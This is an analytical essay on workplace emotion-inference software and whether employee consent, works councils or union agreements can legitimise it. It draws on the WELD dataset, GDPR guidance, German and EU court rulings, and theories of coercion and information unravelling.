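*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) proposes a trial that would not fill the gap either. It would divide about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm into three groups. One would have no organised way to voice concerns, another would answer surveys led by people, and the third would talk to a conversational AI. The researchers would then compare wellbeing and performance ratings over time. They expect that AI may collect suggestions better but leave people feeling less heard. The trial has no results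 yet, and it tests AI that asks workers what they think, whereas emotion inference infers their feelings without asking.

The argument that emotion inference harms workers more than ordinary monitoring currently rests on interviews and on reasoning about emotional labour. These explain persuasively how the harm could arise, but they don't measure its size. The meta-analyses don't measure it either, because their evidence is about call recording and keystroke counting.

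Researchers could run a useful experiment in a call centre that already analyses its recordings. The employer would randomly choose half of its teams for emotion scoring and leave the rest with the existing analysis, after telling everyone which tools applied to them. Researchers would compare stress, sick leave, resignations and call quality over several months. Supervisors could see the scores in some of the scored teams, and only the agents could see them in the others. If stress rose only where supervisors saw the scores, the harm would come mainly from what managers might do with them. If it rose in both groups of scored teams, being scored would be stressful in itself.

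Some of the harm may come from workers' belief that software can read their emotions, whether or not it can. Researchers could measure this by giving one group random scores and presenting them as real, but this would deceive staff about something that could affect their jobs. Even a trial with real scores would now be difficult to run in the European Union or California because of their bans on such software. Workers elsewhere would have to be free to decline, and those who expected the scoring to upset them most would probably decline first, so the trial would tend to underestimate the harm.

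## Signed consent at a Chinese technology company

From November 2021 to May 2024, a software company in China used its existing office security cameras to infer its staff's emotions from their faces. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) published the readings for other researchers and reported that every participant had given informed consent. The paper also gives the terms staff agreed to, so the case is a good test of whether signed consent can make emotion inference at work legitimate.

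### What the company recorded

The ceiling cameras in an open-plan office covered the desks. Every ten seconds, commercial software analysed each visible face and returned seven probabilities adding up to 1, for neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, disgusted and angry. One employee accounts for 187,933 records, or about 522 hours in front of the camera.

The first version of the paper reports 38 employees and 733,651 records over 30.5 months. The revised version of September 2026 reports 49 people and 733,780 records over 30.1 months. The first version left out 129 test records, which equals the difference between the two totals, so the 11 extra people seem to have added almost no data.

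Sun combined the readings with personnel records of job titles and departures, and with managers' ratings of each employee's personality. The paper quotes one manager describing an employee as "unstable minded, easily affected". Sun also calculated 32 more measures for each person, such as how much their mood varied, and estimated how strongly each employee's mood influenced each colleague's.

A model trained on these measures identified without error which employees had left. Its accuracy is probably inflated, because it also used each person's length of service and number of records, which depend partly on when they left. Sun nevertheless suggests that such predictions could give employers three months' warning of a resignation.

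Like other inferences from faces, the readings may not match what people feel. Sun found that human raters agreed with the software on 88.2% of 1,000 frames, but did not compare its readings with what employees said they felt. The revised version also acknowledges that the software is biased towards reading neutral faces as angry.

### The terms staff agreed to

The company told employees about its monitoring policy when it hired them. According to the revised version, they also signed a form each year, and the uses of the monitoring included internal management. Employees could leave the research at any time, and Sun reports telling them that leaving would not affect their jobs, pay or relationships at work.

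Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee. Sun reports that the study was exempt because the risk was minimal, the monitoring was already part of routine operations, and the researchers had removed identifying details and collected nothing sensitive apart from the emotion probabilities. The revised version has a placeholder where the number of the exemption decision should be.

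The second ground is partly convincing, because research on existing recordings adds less risk than installing new cameras. But accepting it lets an employer reduce the scrutiny of emotion research by starting the monitoring first. Publication also added a risk, because strangers could now study the readings.

### Consent to the research and to the monitoring

Employees could refuse to take part in the research, but this right did not cover the monitoring. Sun does not state whether the cameras kept scanning the faces of people who declined. If they did, the employer's system still included people who were left out of the published dataset.

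Of the four conditions for valid consent, only capacity is not in doubt here.

Staff had some information about the research, though part of it may have been wrong. According to the first version, the researchers told participants that no identifiable video would be kept. But it also describes the original video as stored on encrypted servers that authorised researchers can access. Unless the two passages concern different footage, the researchers did not follow the terms staff had agreed to.

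Their identities were also less well protected than Sun suggests. Sun claims that at least three people share every combination of job category, employment status and recording period, but the sales category has only two people. The dataset also includes average emotional profiles for 21 job titles. With 38 people across 21 titles, at least four must have been the only person with their title, so the average for each of those titles is one person's record. Sun acknowledges that former colleagues might be able to narrow down who someone is.

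Employees knew less about the monitoring. Someone who reads in a security policy that the office has cameras will expect the company to look for thieves, but probably not to estimate who will resign. Sun considers the existing cameras an advantage because people change their behaviour when they actively take part in a study, so the data are better if employees are not thinking about the recording.

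Whether participation in the research was voluntary depends on whether staff believed the promise of no consequences. Sun concedes that fear for their careers may have influenced them. The paper reports no complaints during or after the study, but employees who were afraid of their managers would also have stayed quiet. The number of people who declined would be better evidence. Employees seem to have had no way to refuse the monitoring itself except to work somewhere else.

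Employees who withdrew from the research could only partly undo their participation. The published data carry an open licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt them. Sun adds conditions, including a ban on using the data for surveillance or hiring, and threatens to revoke access from anyone who breaks them, but cannot retrieve existing copies. By the end, 20 of the 38 employees had left the company, so the yearly form did little for them.

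The research therefore had a consent procedure with serious flaws. The monitoring had only notice, because an employee who disagreed had nothing to refuse.

### What European law makes of such consent

The GDPR did not govern the Chinese company, although Sun claims to have applied its principles. The regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 43, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, adds that consent should not be a valid legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. The recital gives public authorities as an example but does not mention employers.

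Regulators have applied the same reasoning to employers. The main source is *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until the EDPB replaced it in 2018. The Working Party concluded that employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when accepting or refusing has no consequences at all. For most data processing at work, it wrote, the legal basis "cannot and should not" be consent.

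The opinion also covers automated monitoring of workers' facial expressions through video, a case very close to WELD. The Article 29 Working Party regarded such monitoring as disproportionate and therefore generally unlawful, with at most a few marginal exceptions. On this view, signed consent would not have helped the company, because consent does not make disproportionate processing acceptable.

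The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give an example of valid consent at work. A film crew will film in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends, without penalty. To match this example, the Chinese company would have had to offer anyone who declined an equally good desk out of the cameras' view for two and a half years, with no effect on their career.

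Consent also has to be specific. An organisation with several purposes needs separate consent for each, so this company would have to ask separately about security, management and research. The EDPB calls the gradual widening of purposes after people have agreed "function creep". Using security footage to build a model that predicts who will resign is a clear example.

Employers may offer some incentives for consent. In one EDPB example, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones, so she has lost only an incentive. In another, an app stops working properly when a user withdraws consent. This is a detriment, so her consent was never valid. An employer might similarly be able to stop a small bonus when a worker withdraws, but could not give that worker worse shifts. The employer would have to prove that the worker had a real choice.

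According to Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent*, the Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC for relying on its staff's consent where consent was not appropriate. JD Supra, a legal news site, summarises the authority's view that an organisation must not appear to rely on one legal basis while relying on another. An employer who would scan everyone's face regardless should therefore not ask for permission, because asking misleads staff into thinking they can refuse.

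German law is more open to employees' consent. Section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act requires an assessment of the employee's dependence and the circumstances in which they agreed. Consent may be freely given in particular if the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee pursue the same interests. The German government's explanatory notes give a workplace health programme and permission to use the company's computers privately as examples of advantages, and birthday lists as an example of shared interests.

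The German rule does not treat every agreement between employer and employee as suspect. But a gain is only evidence that the employee agreed freely, and the law does not let an employer buy consent to whatever it wants. A worker who accepts €20 a month because she fears being the only one to refuse has gained money without choosing freely. For platform workers, the EU's Platform Work Directive goes further and rules out consent.

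### What makes an agreement unfree

Philosophers disagree about why unequal power might undermine consent. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) argues that threats can coerce people but offers normally do not. It distinguishes the two by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A threat would leave someone worse off than the baseline if they refused, while an offer would leave them better off if they accepted.

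Requiring someone to sign a consent form looks like an offer when it is a condition of being hired, because an applicant has no job to lose, but it is a threat when an employee who expects to keep her job will be dismissed for refusing.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat therefore depends on the baseline, and Nozick noted that "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip a beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

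After two years of cameras, emotion inference had become normal at the Chinese company. If the employer had proposed to switch it off for people who worked weekends, that would have been an offer relative to what was normal, but a threat relative to what workers were owed, provided that they are entitled not to have their emotions inferred. So we have to decide what employers may do before we can decide whether the workers were coerced.

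In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves them no reasonable alternative and is wrong to make. A patient who must choose between an amputation and death has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon does not coerce her, and her consent is valid. Similarly, an employer does not coerce a worker merely because the worker badly needs the job. Defenders of emotion inference can use this argument, since employers may legitimately require uniforms, politeness and recorded calls. Their opponents have to explain why requiring access to a worker's feelings is different.

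Serena Olsaretti judges whether a choice is voluntary by the chooser's options rather than the proposer's conduct. In her account, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Her example is a woman who is free to leave a city surrounded by desert but would die if she did. The woman does not stay voluntarily, even though nobody threatens her.

By this standard, a programmer with three other job offers may be consenting freely, while a colleague who signs the same form but whose residence permit depends on the job may not be. The employer cannot tell the difference from their signatures, so regulators have a practical reason to presume that employees' consent is not free.

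An agreement made for lack of alternatives can still be binding, as the patient's consent to the amputation is, so people who need a wage can validly agree to their jobs. But their signatures don't prove that the terms are fair, and the employer has to justify the monitoring in another way.

None of these accounts deals with ignorance, which can invalidate consent even when workers have excellent alternatives. People can decide what to say, but find it much harder to foresee what software will infer about them. Inoshita describes a stage in the spread of AI in which systems in people's surroundings infer emotions they have not expressed. The resulting labels can circulate before people have worked out how they feel. An employer could list every current inference on the consent form, but next year's model might draw new ones from records the employer already has.

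### When refusing gives the answer away

Even well-informed workers who face no threat can have little real choice. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains this with an example from economics. A seller has a crate that holds up to 100 oranges, and the buyer can't count them before buying. A seller with 100 will say so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that anyone who stays silent has fewer than 100, so a seller with 99 also does better by speaking up. The same reasoning applies down to the seller with one orange. Economists call this unravelling.

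Suppose software would score ten workers for calmness under pressure, with one worker at each score from 1 to 10. Each worker knows their own score, but the employer can see it only if the worker consents. The employer promises not to punish anyone who refuses, but assumes that each worker who refuses has the average score of all who refuse.

| Round | Scores of those refusing | Score the employer assumes | Who now does better by consenting |
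|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At first the employer treats everyone as a 5.5, so the five workers with higher scores gain by consenting. Refusal then suggests a score between 1 and 5, so the workers with 4 and 5 gain by consenting too. Eventually only the worker with the lowest score has a reason to refuse, and the employer knows that worker's score anyway.

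No one threatened these workers, and each of the nine who consented did better than if they had refused at that point. But the five who scored below 5.5 ended up worse off than if the employer had never asked. The worker who scored 10 gained 4.5 points and the worker who scored 1 lost 4.5. Across all ten, the gains and losses cancelled out.

Under an opt-out clause like the one at the Chinese company, an employer can forbid managers to penalise people who refuse, but a manager who knows who refused may still draw conclusions about them. It would help if an outside body collected the forms and the employer never learned who had declined. The monitoring would also have to look the same for everyone, so that it didn't reveal who had declined.

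Advantages for workers who consent can start the process. If a worker with a score of 10 gains by consenting, that gain would count under the German rule as evidence that the worker agreed freely. The assessment is made for one person's consent at a time, so it leaves out the effect on colleagues.

Unraveling will seldom be this neat in real workplaces. Peppet notes that a seller who has not counted the oranges has nothing to disclose and cannot prove that he hasn't counted. Similarly, workers rarely know what score the software would give them, so refusal is weak evidence of a low one. Some people refuse on principle, or because they expect the software to misread them. But refusing can still hurt a worker if the manager believes, even wrongly, that people who refuse have something to hide. The chief development officer of a company that was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, predicted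 that opting out would put "more of a flag on you" than joining.

Social norms can also stop unravelling. When some American colleges made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an admissions test, applicants with good scores had an incentive to send them. In a study of about 3,000 applicants, those who were African-American or female more often withheld reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that these applicants shared a belief that the test was unfair. Workers who regard emotion inference as unfair might refuse it in the same way, but Peppet expects norms to do little to protect information with economic value.

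Peppet concludes that giving people control over their information protects them poorly, because they can be pressured to disclose it. Forbidding employers to ask does not work well either, since the workers with the best scores will volunteer them. Forbidding people to disclose facts about themselves would restrict their speech. The most effective rule forbids the employer to use the information, however the employer learned it. The US Congress adopted a similar rule in 2008, when it barred health insurers from using genetic information against the people they insure.

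### Whether refusing to accept consent is paternalistic

Suppose a nurse wants software to warn her when she is becoming stressed, so she can take a break before making a mistake. She knows the software is often wrong, and nobody has pressured her to use it. A rule that disregards her consent looks paternalistic.

She can have the software without giving her employer any data. The Article 29 Working Party accepts an employer giving staff fitness trackers that record steps, heartbeat and sleep, provided only the employee can see the health data. It advises the employer to check the manufacturer's privacy policy first. A stress monitor could work the same way and leave her the final say that Inoshita wants people to have over their own emotions.

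Private feedback does not remove the problem entirely, because the nurse could show her manager six months of calm readings when she applies for promotion. Other applicants would then have a reason to show theirs, and a manager might wonder about those who did not. So the employer would also have to be barred from considering such readings, even when a worker offers them.

Under that ban, she can still tell her manager that she is exhausted and ask for fewer night shifts, but she can't show a chart, which a sceptical manager might have believed more readily. If the rule existed only to protect her from an unreliable tool whose limits she understands, it would be fair to call it paternalistic.

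The better reason is the effect on her colleagues. The rule restricts her mainly to protect others, as a limit on factory smoke does. Peppet calls rules against using information inherently paternalistic because they prevent a trade that both sides want, but paternalism usually means restricting people for their own good. Many of the people this rule restricts would also choose it. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about working hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). If every worker would prefer a nine-hour day but each would lose by being the only one to stop at nine, a law can carry out their judgement instead of overruling it.

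A law is one way to solve that problem. Workers can also solve it through a body that refuses for all of them, so that no one's refusal stands out.

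## Works councils in Germany

Employees in German private workplaces with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council without joining a trade union. The employer can act on some matters, including monitoring technology, only if the council agrees, as Berlin's Business Location Center tells investors in *German Works Council Constitution Act*. The council can therefore refuse such technology on behalf of all employees.

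Suppose an insurer wants software that scores the warmth and irritation in messages its service agents type to customers. No works agreement can lift the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, but the ban covers faces and voices, not written text.

### From the plan to a works agreement

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, the insurer has to inform the council of its plan in good time, and since 2021 the Act has expressly mentioned the use of AI. The council also has help that an agent deciding alone whether to sign a consent form does not. It can ask for any documents it needs, such as the vendor's description of how it trained and tested the model, and it can call in an expert. A council usually has to show that it needs outside advice, but the Act presumes the need when the council has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert, though the two sides still have to agree on the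 details.

The council's strongest right comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". To protect employees' personal rights, German courts read "designed" as "suitable", according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. The section would therefore apply even if the insurer were buying the software only to please customers. Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour.

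The Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, has applied this reading very broadly. Its 2016 decision *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* held that an employer needed the works council's agreement to let visitors post comments on its Facebook page, because they could comment on how employees behaved or performed. If a page of customers' comments counts as a monitoring device, software that scores agents' own messages surely does. Software that shows managers only team averages would probably count too if managers could work out one person's score from the averages, as they often can in small teams.

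The council can refuse the software or agree on conditions. It might insist that only the agent sees individual scores, that managers never use them in appraisals, and that the insurer deletes them after a month. If the insurer starts without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, warns that these rights can significantly affect a project's timetable. Delay gives the council bargaining power even when it expects to lose.

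If the works council and the insurer agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the insurer and applies directly to employees. An employee cannot give up a right under the agreement unless the council consents. If the agreement forbids managers to use individual scores, an agent who hopes for promotion cannot release her manager from the rule on her own. This helps prevent the unravelling described earlier, in which workers with good scores volunteer them and leave everyone else under suspicion.

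### When the council says no

If a works council refuses to agree to the software, either side can turn to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. If the vote is tied, the board discusses the matter again and then votes with the chair included. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, so a council can force a neutral hearing but cannot be sure of blocking the software.

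The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 46/15* (2017) describes how an insurer and its central works council, which represents staff across the company, went through this procedure over software that counted work without inferring emotion. The insurer had 38 claims offices and wanted "workload statistics" on the people who handled claims. In June 2012 a conciliation board approved the statistics and wrote the rules for them.

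The software recorded the number of letters each employee dealt with, the number of calls they answered, the length of those calls, the time spent on follow-up work and the number of overdue cases, among other things. At the end of each week it compared these figures with the average for the employee's group, over one, four and 26 weeks. The group leader saw a figure only if it differed from the average by more than a set margin, which was 20% for calls answered. If the difference persisted over 26 weeks in one of six main measures, the leader had to discuss it with the employee.

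The board had included safeguards. Senior managers saw no names, access to the reports expired after 12 or 26 weeks, and the company had to delete personal data within 400 days. Two lower courts rejected the council's challenge. In April 2017 the Bundesarbeitsgericht declared the whole agreement invalid, nearly five years after the board imposed it.

The judges tested whether the statistics were proportionate, following much the same steps as the GDPR's legitimate interests test. They accepted that an employer may want to find out who is overloaded, but doubted that these statistics would help. The software counted completed work without accounting for its difficulty or quality, so it measured output instead of workload. At the hearing, neither side could show that the figures would reveal why employees differed.

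The judges then assumed, in the employer's favour, that it needed the figures, although they could not see why random samples would not be enough. The agreement was still invalid because it let the employer record almost every step of the job throughout the working day, indefinitely. Employees would feel constant pressure to keep any of their figures from standing out. Deleting old reports did not relieve this pressure, since new ones arrived every week.

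Employees also could not tell whether they would appear in the report, because the margin depended on their colleagues' results. Suppose Eva answers 85 calls a week and the other four people in her group answer 60, 115, 120 and 120. The average is 100, so Eva is 15% below it and does not appear in the report to her leader. If the colleague with 60 calls leaves and a new one answers 100, the average rises to 108. Eva is now 21% below it and appears in the report, though her work has not changed.

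Scoring the warmth of every message would probably fail for similar reasons. It would be just as continuous, and an agent would have even less idea of what score to expect. Ignoring customers' anger in the score would be like ignoring the difficulty of cases when counting them. Emotion scores also seem more intrusive, since most people expect an employer to count their letters but not to estimate their temper. However, the judges did not rule out all monitoring, and suggested that the board could have limited the statistics to a fixed period and to offices with unusual productivity. A one-month trial in a department with many complaints might therefore have a better chance.

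The council had opposed the statistics, but the same limit applies to agreements a council signs willingly, because the Act requires both the employer and the council to protect employees' personality rights.

The council wanted the board to add rules protecting employees' health, arguing that the statistics would put them under mental strain. The judges rejected this because a board can make such rules only after someone has established a specific hazard, normally through the employer's risk assessment. A council that fears stress from emotion scoring would do well to demand that assessment before negotiations begin.

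### What a council cannot make lawful

German data protection law allows employers to process employees' data on the basis of a works agreement. In *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how much such an agreement can justify.

MK worked for a company and chaired its works council. The company's parent group was introducing Workday, a cloud system for personnel records, and the company wanted to test the system with real data. In July 2017 the company and the council agreed on what data could be sent to the parent's server in the United States, such as names, starting dates and work telephone numbers. MK complained that the company had also sent his salary details, private contact details, tax number, nationality and marital status. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a test.

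The Bundesarbeitsgericht asked the EU court whether a works agreement has to meet all the GDPR's requirements, and how closely judges may check it. One argument for leaving the decision to the employer and the council was that they know the workplace and usually balance the interests involved fairly.

The EU court acknowledged that employers and works councils are generally well placed to judge what a workplace needs. But it ruled that works agreements must satisfy the GDPR's general principles, its requirement of a legal basis and its rules on sensitive data. National judges must be able to review compliance in full, including whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any clause that does not comply. Employers and councils may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that improperly weaken the protection of employees' data.

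The council's approval therefore cannot make unnecessary processing necessary. Our insurer would still have to show that scoring agents' messages serves its purpose, and that asking customers whether they were satisfied would not work as well. Budapest Bank failed to show this for its voice analysis. A works agreement can still limit who sees the scores and how long the company keeps them, and these limits would help the insurer's case.

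The Bundesarbeitsgericht awarded MK only €200, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union digest of national rulings. The German judges did not examine whether the works agreement complied with the GDPR because MK had narrowed his claim at the hearing, according to *Germany*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Court of Justice's ruling lets any employee with a claim question what the council signed, but someone has to bring the case, and few people would sue their employer for €200.

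### Austria's stronger veto

*Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) groups Austria with Germany and the Netherlands as countries where employers need a works council's approval for monitoring technology. Austria gives the council more power over the most intrusive systems. Under its Labour Constitution Act, a monitoring system that affects human dignity needs the council's consent, and no conciliation board can give consent in its place. Emotion scoring would very likely affect human dignity. A system that violates human dignity is unlawful even if the council consents.

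The Austrian council can also withdraw its permission if the agreement sets no end date, because either side can then cancel it at any time without notice. In Germany either side can usually cancel with three months' notice, but an agreement on monitoring continues to apply until the two sides or a board replace it. So Austrian law comes closer to the ordinary idea of consent, which people can refuse or withdraw.

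In Austrian workplaces without a council, the employer needs each employee's consent to such a system. This protects workers who feel able to refuse, but others face the same pressure to sign that made the Chinese company's consent forms doubtful.

### What happens when workers have a say

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran an experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms to see whether consultation can improve a technology. Participants used a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and changes to its design affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

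This is encouraging evidence that one side's gain in a negotiation need not be the other's loss. But the participants were judging their own compromise, and a group tends to think well of a compromise it has just worked out. The simulation also put nobody's job or pay at risk, and firms that host an experiment on consultation may get on better with their councils than most. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

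The simulated system was also a task-assignment tool, not an emotion tool. Task assignment can often be slowed or rearranged to suit both sides, but with emotion scores, managers may want to know exactly what agents want to keep private. A compromise could be to show each agent only their own scores, though managers might then see little reason to buy the software.

Burdin and colleagues studied real workplaces and found that employers monitor more where workers have representatives. Their model shows why this is possible. In their model, an employer dismisses a worker after seeing both poor output and little effort. The probability of dismissal for a worker who makes little effort is (1 − π)μ, where π is the probability of good output and μ is the probability that the employer can see the worker's effort. If π is 0.8 and monitoring raises μ from 0.3 to 0.7, the risk of dismissal rises from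 6% to 14%, which gives the worker a stronger reason to try hard.

Workers who resent monitoring also lose some of their commitment, which hurts the employer. If representatives restrict the use of the data in dismissals, so that μ is effectively only 0.5, the risk of dismissal is 10% and the employer gets less deterrence for its money. But workers resent monitoring less when they know that someone is enforcing limits on it. If the gain in commitment outweighs the lost deterrence, an employer has more reason to buy the software when its workers have representatives.

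The researchers tested this with a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. Large firms tend to have both, so the researchers also compared workplaces just above and just below the number of employees at which many countries' rules on representation change. These workplaces should closely resemble each other apart from their representation. Representation increased monitoring in this comparison too.

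Burdin and colleagues think that representatives make monitoring acceptable to workers by negotiating safeguards. The same figures would appear if representatives were too weak to stop monitoring or accepted it in return for something else. The survey question on analytics does not distinguish firms looking for bottlenecks from firms looking for people to dismiss. Burdin and colleagues also cite work that associates councils with more formal appraisals and higher job satisfaction. That supports their reading, although appraisal interviews are much older and more familiar than emotion inference. Another study they cite, on Germany, found that councils reduced the use of digital technologies except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Perhaps councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of other technologies.

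Evidence from the Nordic countries is similar. TUAC points to findings in the OECD's survey report that algorithmic management did less harm where workers had substantial influence over company decisions and took a real part in introducing the tools.

A council's influence also depends on what it has time for. For *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo (2024) held 14 interviews at a large German food-delivery company that had gained a works council after long labour disputes. The company's app continually tracked couriers' location, speed and response times. The researchers found no evidence that the company used this tracking to profile and discipline individuals. But the system's workings were opaque, and the company knew far more about them than the council did. The council's main struggles were over the couriers' precarious jobs, and data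 was a lower priority. Most of the interviews were with managers and council members, so the study provides less evidence of what ordinary couriers thought.

Wotschack and colleagues review earlier research in which employees tended to welcome assistance systems such as smart wearables if they kept control of the data and the device clearly made their work easier. An emotion score that goes to a supervisor would meet neither condition.

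### Can a council consent for a worker?

There is a good case for letting a council decide. It can demand documents and hire an expert, whereas a worker asked to consent usually has only the consent form. It can refuse without revealing which workers objected, and the Act forbids employers to put council members at a disadvantage because of their office. Its decisions also protect workers equally, whether or not they have other job offers.

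The strongest objection is that an agreement binds people who would have refused. Majorities at work settle many things for everyone, such as canteen hours, because one canteen cannot suit every employee's schedule. But emotion-scoring software could leave out anyone who objects. An employee's feelings are also her own in a way that canteen hours are not. We would not let a patient's relatives outvote her on an operation, however well informed they were.

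An individual right to opt out could meet this objection, but employers would again see who refused, which is the problem the council was supposed to solve.

This suggests that a council has a much better claim to refuse scoring on everyone's behalf than to accept it. If the council refuses, the workers who wanted scoring lose little, and they can still use a private tool that reports only to them. If it agrees, the workers who objected have software assessing their feelings every day. The council's agreement shows that informed people negotiated the terms, but not that each worker gave permission.

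A council also bargains about many things at once, and may give up some privacy to save jobs. Suppose a firm with 400 factory workers and 60 service agents offers to keep the factory open for three years if the council lets it score the agents' messages. If everyone voted according to their own interests, 87% would accept, and the agents would lose privacy to protect the factory workers' jobs. Even agents who sympathised with the factory workers could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

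Such a trade can be reasonable, since a worker may prefer a monitored job to no job, and a council that never gave anything up would get little in return. But after *MK v K GmbH*, a promise to keep the factory open could not make the scoring necessary, so an agent could challenge the scoring in court. The ruling rules out some of the most tempting bargains, which protects minorities but leaves the council less to bargain with.

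*Mitbestimmung wirkt* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a council's composition matters as well as its existence. In a firm like the one above, a council with no service agents could sign away the agents' privacy without hearing from any of them. One way for employees to respond is to make a proposal, which the council must put on its agenda within two months if 5% of staff support it. Three agents could not force a discussion this way, but 23 could.

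### Who has a council

Most German employees have no works council. Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025), in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung*, report a representative survey of employers in 2024. Among private workplaces with at least five staff, 7% had a council, and those with a council employed 37% of the staff. In 1996 the figures were 12% and 49%.

| Workplaces with at least five staff, 2024 | Share of employees with a council |
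|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 75% |
| Information and communication | 39% |
| Business services | 28% |
| Retail | 17% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 9% |

The figures by sector, which include the public sector's equivalent bodies, suggest that a bank's or insurer's own service agents usually have a council. Agents at an outside call centre, which probably falls under business services, usually do not, so a company can escape its council's veto over new tools by outsourcing the calls. Coverage varies even more by workplace size, from 2% of employees in workplaces with five to nine staff to 84% in those with more than 200.

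These gaps arise because a council exists only if employees elect one. About 14% of all private-sector employees work in places that have another form of representation, such as a staff spokesperson or a round table, sometimes alongside a council. These other bodies lack a council's co-determination rights. In a workplace without a council, the Act requires the employer to consult staff on measures that might affect their health and safety. Emotion scoring might well qualify, given the evidence linking monitoring to stress, but the employer could still introduce it after hearing their objections.

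## Union agreements in call centres

In the United Kingdom and the United States, hardly any call-centre agents have a works council, so their representatives are usually trade unions. Neither country gives unions the kind of legal veto that a German works council has. What a union obtains depends on how much trouble it can cause the employer and on what the law requires the employer to discuss.

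### Scores and pay in Britain

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Representatives said the resulting scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

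Some workers' scores dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. Managers and the software's developers told them that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it also penalises certain accents or neurodivergent agents. A union could test the claim without seeing the vendor's code by having agents with different accents read the same script in different moods and comparing their scores. It could also ask for a written promise that tone will never affect pay, which the employer could give without losing anything if the software ignores tone.

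In some of these call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a bad score. Agents there felt less negative about the software, although employers who allow reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the software produced the scores, so a review can involve weighing one person's opinion of the call against a score that neither the agent nor the manager can explain.

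Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. By then the firm may have signed with a vendor, and the union has to ask it to write off money it has already spent. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers need to bargain over the introduction and design of such systems, because being told shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

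Even a good agreement can be hard to enforce in Britain. The law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract between the union and the employer unless they state in writing that it is. Terms on pay usually become part of each worker's employment contract, so an agent could sue over a lost bonus. A promise to consult the union before buying software usually does not, so if the employer breaks it, the union can only protest or strike.

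### What unions have written into contracts

*Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), a set of training slides from AFSCME, an American union of mainly public employees, offers sample wording for negotiators. Under this wording, any automated inference "must be independently verified" and cannot be the only basis for discipline. The employer must also give notice and bargain before introducing, expanding or modifying electronic monitoring.

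The slides start from a clause about surveillance cameras and replace "cameras" with a definition of electronic monitoring that includes the analysis of workers' communications, behavioural characteristics and biometric information. In call centres, where employers have recorded calls for years, a clause about analysis would stop them from running new software on old recordings, which a clause about recording equipment would not do.

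If the software reports that an agent quoted the wrong fee, a manager can verify this independently by listening to the call. If it reports that the agent sounded irritated, the manager can only add a second opinion. An arbitrator who applied the independent verification clause strictly might find that no employer could meet it for emotion scores, while one who accepted a manager's agreement as verification would give the agent very little protection.

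A clause about discipline also doesn't help the British agent who loses £100, because no one has disciplined her. Pay needs its own clause, and employers are reluctant to give up control over it. The contract that the Communications Workers of America (CWA) signed with AT&T Mobility in February 2023 leaves the commission plan for one group of sales staff "at the sole discretion of the Company", including which activities and measures count. The same contract limits the figures used for discipline. Managers must lower the monthly sales quota for holidays, company training and union duties, and cannot hold a cancelled sale against an employee's quota after 91 days. These rules are a good model for emotion scores, since a union could demand that managers leave out calls about complaints.

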